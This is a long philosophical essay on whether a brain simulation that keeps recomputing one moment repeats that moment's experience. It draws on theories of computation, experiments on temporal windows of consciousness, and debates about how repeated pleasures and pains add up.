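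This makes the strips of metal and the rusty chains irrelevant, since they aren't part of the active material. The arm presumably still fails to do what Klara does, because nothing in it is disposed to respond to the water. The stuck simulator passes, because its circuits respond to their inputs as they always have. It remains unclear how many inputs a machine must be able to handle. The calculator might still be adding if only its 2, 3 and plus keys worked, but if it could respond only to 2 plus 3, it would be hard to distinguish from a card with a 5 printed on it.

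### From rerunning to copying

The physicist Igor Salom thinks no such line can be drawn between computing and copying. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020), he assumes for the sake of argument that classical physics, which leaves out quantum effects, can fully explain consciousness. He then derives a series of consequences that he calls theorems, though he puts the word "proof" in quotation marks.

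He begins with the claim that if two beings behave alike in every relevant respect, including how they talk about their own feelings, then either both are conscious or neither is. An android with a computer for a brain could therefore be conscious, and so could a simulated android in a virtual world. The computer's speed doesn't matter, because nobody inside the simulation could notice it. Its materials don't matter either, so it could be a wooden Turing machine that reads and writes the symbols X and O in the sand of a very long beach. On this view, if that machine simulates an android catching its finger in a door, the android is in agony.

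According to another of the theorems, if a system goes through exactly the same process again, the same experience arises again. Salom changes the machine so that it writes each new state on a fresh row below the last, leaving a complete record in the sand. He then moves the wooden head back to the top without erasing the record. The head reads each row and works out the next one, which is already there. The stuck simulator's next array is likewise unchanged, but the simulator stays on one row while the wooden head moves down them.

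Salom asks whether the agony returns. If it does, he thinks the clicking of a few gears over unmoving sand must be enough to produce it, and he wonders why a person running a finger along the rows wouldn't produce it too. If it returns only when the head reaches blank sand and starts carving again, the movement of the sand must be what matters, and it shouldn't matter what moves the sand. So he imagines running the simulation again further down the beach, first with the original head and then with one that merely copies each symbol from the earlier run. The sand moves the same way both times. He connects the two heads with a series of hybrids and argues that no step in the series could account for the loss of an experience. He concludes that, if classical physics is enough, a brain has no more power to produce experience than writing out a certain long number does.

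Salom regards this as a reason to look to quantum mechanics. He argues against another possible conclusion, that neither brains nor numbers produce any experience, on the grounds that even an illusion of experience would then have nothing to be about.

People who think that feeling depends on living tissue will reject Salom's first step, because they deny that similar behaviour guarantees similar experience. Supporters of integrated information theory will reject it too. Computationalists will probably accept his argument up to the beach example, and they have a good answer to his question about the finger. The head works out each row from the one above, while the finger only feels the symbols. Salom objects that the clicking gears affect nothing. But by another of his theorems, an experience doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so it shouldn't matter that the result of the clicking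 goes unused.

The best place for a computationalist to stop is the copying head. If a gust of wind turns an X into an O in the row that the computing head is about to read, the error may spread down the beach and change the course of the android's life. The copying head takes its symbols from the old run, so the same gust wouldn't affect what it writes. Salom accepts that computing and copying differ mathematically, but he says that in classical physics there is only wood and sand in motion. This conclusion is too quick, because which row of sand sets the gears moving is as much a physical fact as where the sand goes.

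The hybrid heads are a harder problem. A series of small steps between two cases doesn't show that the cases are alike, but the computationalist still has to say what the intermediate cases feel, if anything. Bostrom's fractions of an experience are one option. Such hybrids could arise in practice, because programmers often save time by storing the results of calculations and looking them up later. A well-written simulator might detect on the second pass that its input hadn't changed and reuse the stored result. It would then do almost no computing, and few computationalists would think that it was causing any pain. A less thorough simulator might look up the results for half the brain and recalculate the rest.

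### Replaying a brain's activity into itself

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) summarise a thought experiment they published in 2022. Scientists record the exact activity of every neuron in someone's brain during a conscious experience, then play it back into the same neurons. Each neuron does what it did before, but the playback now causes its activity instead of signals from other neurons. If brain activity is enough for consciousness, the experience should occur again. It should also occur if the scientists disconnect the neurons and scatter them, because the connections play no part in the playback. Gidon, Aru and Larkum think this is absurd.

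Zuboff had told a similar story, which ends with neurons scattered across the universe and a small device stimulating each one at the right moment. Maudlin points out that this isn't necessarily a problem for computationalists, because neurons that have no effect on one another aren't running a program. The same answer works for the 2022 thought experiment, but the newer paper is harder to answer because it leaves the connections in place.

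Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulated a small visual system. It has five identical neurons in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it, and two input nodes that stand for the relay between the eyes and the visual cortex. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one node, and a single neuron fires. The researchers recorded the voltage of all five neurons under green light.

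The replay used a simulated voltage clamp, a laboratory instrument that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current whenever the two differ. The target was the green recording. With no light, the clamp supplied the current that the input nodes would have supplied. Under red light, it made up only for the missing node. Under green light, it injected nothing because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording.

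In this last case the neurons affect one another exactly as they would with the clamp off. But while the clamp is on, all five would fire the same way under any light. The network can no longer respond differently to red, so on Chalmers's definition it is performing a different computation. If experience depends on the computation, then switching on an instrument that does nothing can alter or even end the experience. The paper calls such an instrument a counterfactual eraser.

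The five simulated neurons stand in for whatever computation the reader thinks is conscious. The argument doesn't require that they see green, and the study doesn't measure any experience. The clamp has nothing to do under green light, as one would expect in a simulation that repeats itself exactly. The argument would be much the same without the simulation, but the simulation usefully shows that an ordinary laboratory technique could play the part of Olympia's floats and chains. In a living brain, random noise would keep pushing the neurons off target, so the clamp would always have to correct them. The puzzle is therefore sharpest for a machine without randomness, such as the stuck simulator.

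The simulator could include a checker that replaces any result that differs from the recorded one, like the unused safeguard in the discussion of Bostrom's insulated wire. Later passes would then give the recorded result whatever the current array contained. On Chalmers's definition, those passes no longer compute the brain's next step, even though the same circuits still perform the same operations on the same numbers. If someone's agony depends on that computation, a programmer could end it by installing a checker that never finds a mistake.

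Gidon, Aru and Larkum compare their eraser to a device in a famous example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man called Jones has decided to commit a crime, and someone has secretly implanted the device in him to make him do it if he changes his mind. Jones commits the crime of his own accord, so the device never acts. Frankfurt thought that Jones was still responsible, even though he couldn't have done anything else. Most people agree, and it is natural to think, similarly, that a device that never acts couldn't lessen someone's pain.

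Under integrated information theory, the eraser reduces consciousness. Supporters of the theory can accept this more easily than computationalists can, because they never thought that experience depended on what a system is doing at the time. The three authors also conclude that people are more likely to attribute consciousness to machines that lack it than to overlook it in machines that have it. Their argument only partly supports this. It counts against the idea that running a program is enough for experience, but a machine might still feel something because of how its parts actually affect one another.

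### What each account of computing costs

The unguarded simulator, the one with an idle safeguard, and playback come out differently depending on what we think makes a pass a computation.

| What computing requires | Recomputation | Recomputation with an idle safeguard | Playback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right states occur in order | Doesn't count, because the state never moves on | Doesn't count | Counts | A rock may count too |
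| The right symbols get written, by any means | Counts only if rewriting a symbol is enough | The same | Counts | Writing out a long number could hurt |
| The machine would respond correctly to every possible state (Chalmers) | Each pass counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Parts that do nothing can decide whether someone is in pain |
| The input actively causes the result (Barnes) | Each pass counts | Each pass counts | Doesn't count | "Active" is hard to define |
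| The working parts have the right dispositions (Klein) | Each pass counts | Each pass counts | Doesn't count | It is unclear how many inputs the machine must handle |

Looking only at states or symbols gives nearly the reverse of what most computationalists want, since it counts the recording as computing and may exclude a machine that carries out every step. Chalmers's definition sorts the two correctly, but it implies that rust in an idle safeguard could end a pain. Looking at the causes actually at work, as Barnes and Klein do in their different ways, seems the most promising approach. It counts recomputation, excludes playback and ignores the safeguard. It leaves questions about borderline cases, such as the hybrid heads and the nearly broken calculator, but those are easier to accept than a pain that depends on the condition of an unused part.

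A computationalist who takes this approach can't dismiss the stuck simulator as a kind of recording. But the machine keeps computing the same single step. If a toothache requires the brain's program to run, and the program runs only when *A* is followed by *B*, then the machine can repeat that step any number of times without producing a toothache. To conclude that repeating the step repeats the pain, we would have to show that a single step is enough to cause pain.

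## How short an experience can be, and whether an unchanging one needs fresh activity

A millisecond (a thousandth of a second) is too short for people to notice. *The unconscious lag between reality and conscious perception* (Michel, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a green disc and then a red disc appear in the same place for 20 milliseconds each. Under good laboratory conditions, people see one yellowish disc and can't tell it from an actual yellow disc. Their visual cortex processes the green disc, but they don't seem to see green.

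Suppose the simulator reproduces this demonstration in one-millisecond steps and gets stuck while the green disc is showing. If a single step is enough for an experience, a million passes might produce a million experiences of green in someone who would never see green in an ordinary run, which is hard to believe. Even so, seeing yellow may not take 40 milliseconds. The brain might need that long to settle on a colour and then produce the experience in an instant.

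### The specious present

You can see a clock's second hand move, but you have to work out that the hour hand has moved. Movement takes time, so seeing it seems to involve taking in more than an instant. Philosophers use the term "specious present", which William James made popular, for the short stretch of time we seem to experience all at once. A commenter on Michel's post gives the example of hearing "Hey Jude" as a single phrase, though perhaps not together with the words that follow. People who accept the idea disagree about how long the specious present lasts.

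According to retentionalism, a brief experience can represent a longer stretch of time. Michel compares this to a flat picture that shows depth. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen describes how each experience of pain could be almost instantaneous but represent the state of the injured body part over the short period leading up to it. Because these periods overlap, the pain would seem continuous.

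According to extensionalism, an experience is itself spread over the stretch of time it represents. Hearing the phrase "Hey Jude" takes as long as the phrase does, and hearing "Hey" is the first part of that experience. One reason to believe this is the principle that an experience must have any temporal property it represents. For example, an experience of change must change, and an experience of something lasting half a second must last half a second. Mogensen attributes this principle to the philosopher Ian Phillips and calls it controversial.

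Suppose the simulator gets stuck recomputing one state as the simulated person hears "Jude" in "Hey Jude". A retentionalist can say that this state still contains a trace of "Hey", so computing it once might produce an experience of the whole phrase. An extensionalist has to say that the experience is spread over hundreds of steps, and that no single step contains more than a small part of it.

An extensionalist who thinks simulated people hear songs as we do should measure their experiences in simulated time, not clock time. Suppose that in an ordinary run the computer takes one second to compute each step, so that half a second of song takes more than eight minutes. If clock time fixed the length of the experience, the person would hear that half second stretched to more than eight minutes, yet they would say that the song sounded normal. The stuck machine's passes can fill a weekend of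 clock time, but they add no simulated time. So a single repeated state could contain a felt stretch of time only if retentionalism is true.

Even if experiences can be brief, a simulation that keeps recomputing one millisecond of brain activity might not feel anything, because an experience may have to last longer than that. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so most cells will be silent in any one-millisecond step, whether they are firing five times a second or fifty. If the brain represents a pain by how often certain cells fire, a single step leaves out most of the information. Parts of the state that change more slowly, such as the strengths of synapses, might still preserve it.

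Hogendoorn (2021) proposes that the brain represents a timeline rather than a single point in time. This would fit retentionalism, because a single state could then represent several moments. But the proposal covers only what the brain represents, not how long the brain takes to represent it.

### Evidence for separate moments of consciousness

In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) compare perception to a film, which looks continuous but consists of still images. In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) defend a two-stage version of this idea, in which the brain first processes its input continuously and unconsciously, sometimes for hundreds of milliseconds, and then a conscious percept occurs.

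Much of the evidence comes from experiments in *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019). A vertical line appears in the centre of a screen for 20 milliseconds. Pairs of lines follow, each pair further from the centre, and viewers see two streams of lines moving outwards. The later lines make the first one invisible. But if the lower half of the first line is shifted slightly to one side, viewers see the same shift all along the stream, even though the other lines are straight.

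The viewers watched one stream and pressed a button to say whether the line shifted left or right. The researchers first adjusted the size of the shift for each person so that a single shift produced about 75 percent correct answers. When they added a second line with the opposite shift, the two shifts cancelled out and correct answers fell to about 50 percent, as if people were guessing. Ten viewers then learned how the display worked and tried to report only the first shift. None of them could when the two shifts were 290 milliseconds apart, but about half could when the gap was 450 milliseconds.

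The most important experiment used three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first and last were in the same direction, and the middle one was in the opposite direction. The middle shift combined with the first rather than with the last, which came only 160 milliseconds later, so closeness in time did not determine which shifts combined. Viewers who tried to report the first shift performed close to chance, but they could report the last one. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the first two shifts fell into one window of processing and the third into the next.

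They also tested when a window begins. When the display started with a straight line and opposite shifts appeared at 330 and 490 milliseconds, viewers could report both shifts. The window therefore seems to open when the display begins, not when the first shift appears.

Michel points out that a baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so if conscious perception takes 400 milliseconds, the batter hits the ball before consciously seeing it leave the pitcher's hand. A commenter on his post suggests instead that people have experiences throughout those 400 milliseconds, but that later ones overwrite earlier ones before anyone can report them.

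Michel replies that the viewers can't identify the first shift even when they have to choose between left and right, which is a more demanding test of whether they saw nothing than asking them to describe what they saw. But they choose after the stream has ended, so this test would also miss an experience that had left no trace by then. The commenter's suggestion therefore seems to me hard to rule out. The stuck simulator is a similar case, because its extra passes also leave the person nothing to report.

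The three-shift experiment was also small. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues tested eleven people and left out two whose answers to the simpler displays didn't show the expected window. Leaving them out was sensible for studying what happens when people have a window of this length, but it means the experiment can't show that everyone has one.

In a later experiment, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) removed a few lines from the middle of the stream (*Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*). They found that the gap disrupted the combining of shifts but didn't end the window. Two shifts can therefore fall into the same window without combining, so a failure to combine isn't a sure sign that a new window has begun.

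In the newest study, *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people watching these displays. About 200 milliseconds after a shifted line appeared, a computer could detect the shift from activity mainly at the back of the head. When this signal appeared depended on which line was shifted, although the viewers saw the shift all along the stream. When the first line was shifted, the activity changed after about 360 milliseconds to a pattern centred further forward. The researchers link this later pattern to what the viewers consciously saw.

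This fits the two-stage model, but the viewers also had to decide which button to press, and the later pattern might partly reflect that decision. Menétrey and colleagues infer from what people could report that the earlier activity was unconscious; the recordings don't show this. They also mention that, instead of opposite shifts cancelling out, one might dominate on each trial, which would produce the same 50 percent.

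Mogensen accepts that the content of experience may change in jumps, but he denies that this shows gaps in consciousness. A modern screen keeps displaying one image until it refreshes, and consciousness could similarly hold one content until the next arrives. Herzog and colleagues write as if people were unconscious between percepts, but Mogensen finds no support for this in their evidence. He seems right, since the viewers' answers show which shifts combined but not whether the viewers were conscious between percepts.

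If consciousness comes in bursts, the simulated person can feel something only if the simulator gets stuck during a burst. If each content lasts until the next one arrives, the person would be feeling something at almost any step where the simulator got stuck. We would then need to know what keeps the content there.

The 450-millisecond figure is not a general limit on experience either. *Postdiction* reviews cases in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one, and gives a range of about 100 to 200 milliseconds. In *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness*, Singhal and Srinivasan (2025) found that images flickering at different speeds interfered with different visual tasks, and concluded that awareness works on several timescales at once.

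There is much less evidence about pain. *A central mechanism enhances pain perception of noxious thermal stimulus changes* reports an experiment in which people rated the pain of heat applied to the arm. Their ratings often changed in abrupt steps, but the researchers took the experience to be continuous and attributed the steps to how people report it. The response to a combination of heat stimuli also wasn't the sum of the responses to each one. The nervous system therefore combines painful signals over time, but this doesn't show whether pain has windows like those in the line experiments.

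### One millisecond and 450 milliseconds

Simulating a window of 450 milliseconds in steps of one millisecond takes 450 different steps. An ordinary run computes them in order and ends at *s*₄₅₀. A run that recomputes the first step 450 times never gets beyond *s*₁. If each pass takes a second, both runs last seven and a half minutes, but the repeating run covers only one millisecond of the window.

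The computer model that Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues built to explain their results shows what goes missing. For each line, the model keeps a number *E*, the evidence that the line has a shift. While a shifted line is on the screen, the evidence builds up, though some of it leaks away:

d*E*/d*t* = −*E*/*τ* + stim

Here stim is 1 for a shift in one direction, −1 for a shift in the other and 0 for a straight line, and *τ*, which controls the leak, is 0.3. With time in seconds, the first millisecond raises *E* from 0 to 0.001. By the time the line disappears, 20 steps later, *E* has reached about 0.019, and the model stores that value until the window ends. But a simulator that keeps recomputing the first step starts from 0 each time, so it gets 0.001 however long it runs. It never reaches the 425-millisecond mark, after which the model combines the evidence from all the lines.

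If an experience requires a period of processing while it is happening, recomputing one step can't produce it. But in the two-stage model, the processing comes before the experience. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* argues from delays of this kind that consciousness needs a minimum period of integration. That may be true of how human experiences come about, but an experience that takes time to produce could still last only an instant.

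So which step the machine gets stuck on could matter a great deal. By the end of a window, the state contains the results of the previous 450 steps. If the percept is brief enough to fit into the next step, recomputing that step might produce it again. If the machine had got stuck 200 steps earlier, it would only repeat unconscious processing. If pain works the same way, a second of toothache might contain just two or three steps that would hurt if the machine got stuck on them.

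The programmer also chooses how long a step is, and a single step could cover 450 milliseconds of the person's life. To compute it correctly, the processors would have to work out how the cells affect one another during that time, probably by doing hundreds of smaller calculations and keeping the results in temporary memory. A machine repeating that step would go through a whole window each time, much like a machine running a short loop. The argument that one step is too short for pain therefore doesn't apply to every simulator that repeats a step.

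### What keeps a steady experience going

A pain that has already begun may not need further computation to continue. Mogensen imagines a mind that feels a constant pain for one second and remembers only the last few milliseconds, and compares it with a mind that feels the same pain for two seconds. The two experiences are alike at every moment, but the longer one seems worse. For a simulation that keeps recomputing one state, the question is what has to happen during the extra second for the pain to continue. If O'Shaughnessy is right that a steady experience is constantly renewed, we might expect to find continuing brain activity that renews it.

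In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) looked for such activity. Their group, the Cogitate Consortium, tested integrated information theory (IIT) against global neuronal workspace theory, according to which we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers who favoured neither collected and analysed the data.

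The study recruited 256 people. Brain scanners tracked blood flow in 120 of them, sensors outside the head measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and electrodes inside the skull recorded brain activity in 34 epilepsy patients. They all watched faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw certain rare targets. The researchers focused on pictures that had nothing to do with the task, so that brain activity related to the task wouldn't confuse the results.

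| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a picture that stays in view | Activity representing it continues at the back of the brain for as long as the person sees it | A burst at the front of the brain 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it appears, then silent storage, then another burst when it disappears |
| What the electrodes recorded | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed activity that lasted as long as the picture | 123 of 655 electrodes at the front responded when the picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts |
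| Main problem for the theory | Areas at the back synchronised only briefly, not throughout the experience | No burst marked the picture's disappearance, although the experience clearly changed |

The results give some support to the idea that a steady experience needs continuing activity. Electrodes at the back of the brain carried information about whether a picture showed a face or an object for as long as the picture was in view. But only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active throughout. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after about half a second, even though people continue to see this for longer.

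The activity might also continue because the face is still on the screen. The eyes keep sending signals about it, and the brain areas that process those signals might stay active whether or not the experience depends on them. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that critics may say they tracked the processing of pictures and not consciousness. They answer that they aimed to test the two theories' predictions, not to find the brain activity responsible for consciousness.

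Supporters of the global workspace theory hold that an experience can continue between two bursts of activity while the brain stores its content silently. A steady pain would then need no fresh burst to keep it going. If the theory had passed the test, this would have supported the view that the stuck simulator feels something. But the second burst was missing, which leaves supporters without an explanation of how the brain registers that the experience has ended. Even during silent storage, the rest of the brain is alive and changing from one millisecond to the next.

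The consortium declined to judge either theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is the limits of the measurements. For example, the electrodes sampled the earliest visual areas at only 12 points, which may be too few to detect lasting synchrony. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

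None of these studies could separate continuing activity from progress to a new state. In a living brain the two always go together, because each millisecond of activity grows out of the one before. The stuck simulator stays active without reaching a new state, so even if brain activity perfectly matched the length of an experience, we still wouldn't know whether recomputation is enough for experience. Supporters of IIT wouldn't apply the results to an ordinary computer anyway, since they think it lacks the right physical structure however active it is.

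A computationalist has more reason to apply these findings, because in an ordinary run the simulated brain should show the same patterns as a real one. A programmer could check this with virtual electrodes. The consortium's electrode results on timing rely on electrical fluctuations at 70 to 150 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about 7 to 14 milliseconds, longer than one step of the simulator. If the machine got stuck recomputing one state, a virtual electrode that read the current array on every pass would record a flat line. It would also record one at a fixed point, where simulated time advances but the state stays the same. So if a steady pain needs the kind of activity these electrodes measure, neither a recomputed state nor a fixed point would be painful.

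## How to add up pleasure and pain when one moment is repeated

Suppose a single pass of the simulator does contain a moment of pleasure. To work out how much pleasure a million passes contain, we need a way to add pleasures up. Happiness is like the power an electric heater draws. A heater that draws a steady two kilowatts uses more electricity the longer it runs, and steady happiness likewise adds up over time. The formula that started the debate, new utility minus old, leaves out this total because it counts only changes in happiness.

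Adding up the subtractions over a whole life shows how much they leave out:

[*u*(*s*₁) − *u*(*s*₀)] + [*u*(*s*₂) − *u*(*s*₁)] + … + [*u*(*s*ₙ) − *u*(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = *u*(*s*ₙ) − *u*(*s*₀)

Every state between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these states all cancel. So a life that starts at level 10, spends forty years at −50 and returns to 10 on its final day has a total value of zero.

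Hedonists usually multiply how good each moment feels by how long it lasts, then add up the results. In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would record a person's pleasure continuously, so that the area under its curve would give the total. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the height of such a curve "moment utility". He distinguished the total from people's memory of an episode, which often depends little on how long the episode lasted. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) defends a similar view, that an enjoyable experience adds to someone's happiness only through its intensity and duration.

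If each step lasts for a time Δ*t*, and *u* now measures happiness per second, the sum is

total = *u*(*s*₁)Δ*t* + *u*(*s*₂)Δ*t* + … + *u*(*s*ₙ)Δ*t*

A contented life now gains value for as long as it continues, even if utility stops rising. But we still need to know how long each step lasts to calculate the sum. Edgeworth and Kahneman were thinking of ordinary people, so they didn't have to choose between clock time and simulated time.

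### Ten thousand passes

Suppose a faster simulator than before takes one millisecond to calculate each one-millisecond step of a person's life. The person is happy at a steady 5 units a second, so each step is worth 0.005 units. In ten seconds of ordinary running, the machine calculates 10,000 steps and the person gains 50 units of happiness.

Now the machine spends the same ten seconds recomputing one of those steps. The table shows the value of this under different ways of counting, and the value if the person were suffering at 5 units a second.

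| What counts | Ordinary happy run | One happy step, 10,000 times | One painful step, 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Passes | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Simulated time, counting the step once | 50 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Distinct moments | 50 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Only experiences longer than one step | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Clock time and passes give the same total here only because each pass takes a millisecond. Simulated time and distinct moments would give different totals at a fixed point, where each step leaves the state unchanged. 10,000 steps there would be worth 50 units by simulated time but only 0.005 by distinct moments.

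An operator who doesn't know which way of counting is right can weight each answer by how likely it seems. Suppose they give a 10 percent chance to counting passes and 90 percent to counting distinct moments:

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 5.0045

The answer is still about 5 if the operator gives some of the 90 percent to the view that one step is too short to feel like anything. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the view the operator thinks is probably wrong. The same calculation for pain gives about −5, so this operator should consider a 48-hour weekend stuck on one moment of agony about as bad as 4.8 hours of ordinary agony.

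Moral theories are often hard to combine in this way because they have no common unit, but it is easier here because all the ways of counting agree that the ordinary run is worth 50. However, the method gives great influence to any theory that produces large enough numbers. If the groups of passes in Pruss's argument also counted as minds, 10,000 passes would produce a number of pains with more than 3,000 digits, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would determine every decision. An operator who takes the 10 percent chance seriously therefore needs a reason to ignore this much smaller one.

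### Whether the same pleasure counts twice

All of this assumes that if the person feels 10,000 equal pleasures, those pleasures together are worth 10,000 times as much as one. Ben Bramble (2016) denies this in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, arguing that a purely repeated pleasure, which brings nothing new in pleasurableness into someone's life, adds nothing in itself to how well that life goes.

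Bramble tries to explain an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which a man called Porky spends many years in a pigsty enjoying crude bodily pleasures with the pigs, and never gets ill, lonely or bored. Porky's life seems worse than a normal human life, however long it lasts, but if pleasures simply add up, enough years in the sty should make it better. Bramble answers that Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive, while love, learning and art keep providing new ones.

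The obvious objection is that familiar pleasures seem worth having. Bramble considers Mary, who enjoys the same coffee every morning, and someone who smells a gardenia for the hundredth time and feels glad to be alive. He replies that such pleasures are often less repetitive than they look, because a new café or a new conversation changes the experience. He adds that even an exact repeat can refresh people and keep them going until something new comes along.

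Neither reply can apply to the stuck simulator, because the passes are exactly alike and none of them can refresh the person. If Bramble is right, the 10,000 passes add no more to the person's life than one does, even if Duplication is true and each pass produces its own pleasure. Even if the wallpaper changed between passes, Bramble could say that the pleasure was the same unless the person enjoyed the new colour.

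Another objection is that variety matters only because people get bored without it. Bramble agrees that variety prevents boredom but thinks it also has value of its own. The stuck person can't get bored, so anyone who still finds the loop pointless must have a reason other than boredom. Bramble may be right about variety, or they may not really believe that the person feels anything.

Bramble also defends valuing variety among pleasures against hedonists who might object that only the amount of pleasure should matter. Bramble answers that the best reason to be a hedonist is the principle that nothing can benefit or harm people without affecting what their experiences are like. Valuing variety fits this principle because variety is a feature of experience.

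A more serious problem is that his claim seems to undermine the value of the ordinary run too. In ten seconds of steady contentment, the pleasure feels the same in the last second as in the first. If repeating a pleasure adds nothing, it is hard to see why continuing one should, and then the ordinary run isn't worth 50 units either. Bramble could count the ten seconds as a single pleasure and give it extra value for being long. But he would then have to explain how one long pleasure differs from many short ones that feel the same, and people disagree about that very difference in the stuck simulator.

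In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, Bramble is more cautious and says that repeated pleasures contribute "little or no" value in themselves. One of his examples is someone who laughs just as hard each time they rewatch a silly sitcom, but seems to be wasting their time. Another comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, who imagined an oyster whose only pleasure is like "floating very drunk in a warm bath". Extra years of this seem to add nothing to the oyster's life.

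Whether repeats add little value or none matters a great deal when a machine can repeat a moment as often as an operator likes. Suppose the first pass is worth 0.005 units of pleasure. If every repeat is worth 1 percent of that, 10,000 passes are worth about 0.5 units, a hundred times as much as one pass, and the total grows without limit as the machine runs. If each repeat is instead worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 0.01 units. So a hedonist who wants to make endless repetition pointless can't just give every repeat the same small value, and has to make the value shrink fast enough from one repeat to the next that the total stays limited.

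### Repeated pain

Bramble extends his claim to pain in *Passé Pains*, though it is harder to believe that repeated pain adds nothing. He points out that some people don't mind certain pains and don't seem worse off for them. Regular blood donors are hardly bothered by the needle, and experienced travellers keep reading through turbulence that still feels uncomfortable. Patients with the rare condition asymbolia report pain but hardly react to it. Bramble thinks that these pains are no longer harmful in themselves because they are no longer new, and that indifference is the right response to them.

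Bramble denies that his view makes the first pain bad and an identical second one harmless. He thinks a person is harmed by their life as a whole containing any pain of that kind, and that we shouldn't work out the value of a life by adding up its moments at all. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018), he even argues that nobody is well or badly off at a particular time. Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, thinks the book's main argument fails. He points out that people often talk about a life that starts badly and gets better, and that it would be a pity to have to call this nonsense. Anyone who sums happiness over time needs Bradley to be right, because they are adding up how well off someone is at each moment.

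Bramble replies that people who think more pain is obviously worse may be imagining a pain that deepens, leads to despair or gets in the way of pleasures. He suspects that all this happens to animals on factory farms, which would make their suffering more than repetition. He thinks that if we set these effects aside, it becomes much easier to believe that repeating an earlier pain does no harm.

None of these applies to the stuck simulator. The person can't despair at the length of the pain, and they miss no pleasure because of it, since their life continues from the same point when the swap comes. Yet if someone really does feel agony on every pass, it still seems bad that the machine keeps running. Bramble's examples do little to remove this impression, because they are about people who have got used to a pain. The stuck person never gets used to it, so if the moment includes terror, they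 feel the same terror on every pass.

Bramble discusses a rival explanation from Gwen Bradford, who thinks that unpleasant feelings are bad for a person unless the person comes to welcome them or stops minding them. On her view, the needle isn't bad for the donor because the donor is indifferent to it. The stuck person's attitude never changes, so each pain they feel would remain bad. Bramble objects that indifference to grief or loneliness can be a sign that someone is too badly hurt to cope. That seems a fair objection to Bradford, but it doesn't make Bramble's own view easier to accept for the machine.

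A case without computers raises the same difficulty. Suppose a torturer erases his victim's memory every night and repeats the same session the next day, so that every day feels exactly the same. If only new kinds of pain harm people, the torturer does no further harm in itself after the first day. He only takes up time in which his victim could have been enjoying something. Few people would accept that, even after setting aside despair and boredom.

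Timmerman and Pereira (2019) argue in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* that if Bramble counts neither repeated pleasures nor repeated pains, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than one of eternal suffering. Suppose two people have already had all the same kinds of pleasure and pain. One then repeats an old joy forever and the other repeats an old agony. Neither adds anything new, so on this view they end up equally well off. Bramble could reply that repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, but Timmerman and Pereira think this difference would be deeply implausible and would have strange consequences for how to make a life go well.

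*Passé Pains* treats pleasure and pain alike, so it implies that endless agony can be as good as endless joy. Timmerman and Pereira say that Bramble can avoid this implication only by letting repetition count, and then he loses his explanation of what is wrong with Porky's life. That would be a real loss, but a hedonist might do better to accept it than to accept the implication.

### A hundred identical copies

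Bramble considers repetition within one life, while Wei Dai considers repetition across lives in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He asks the reader to imagine learning that everyone lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running on separate machines. The copies never affect one another, but they stay identical because they run the same program on the same inputs.

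The organisation that runs the 100 copies has almost no money left. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running, or it can bet everything at a 1 percent chance of winning. If it wins, all 100 copies survive, and if it loses, none do. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so a utilitarian who gives every copy full value should be indifferent. Dai would keep the one copy and thinks most people would too. He takes this as a sign that extra copies add little value. He also notes that few people are impressed by the idea of an AI filling the universe with copies of a single blissful mind.

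In the comments on his post, Dai asked whether this preference comes from partly believing that identical minds share one experience, or from a separate ethical view that two identical experiences aren't worth twice as much as one. One commenter suggested that it is ordinary caution about risk. Another answered that people are cautious with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. Caution could explain this preference in the same way only if the first copy were worth more than the hundredth, which is what Dai was asking about.

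Another commenter imagined that someone else was already running 50 more copies whose future was secure. Being indifferent between the two choices then seems more reasonable, because the simulated world will continue whatever happens. This suggests that people may prefer the safe option because they want somebody to carry on living, rather than because of a view about how pleasures add up. The stuck simulator avoids this problem, since the operator can let the person's life continue after one pass or after 10,000.

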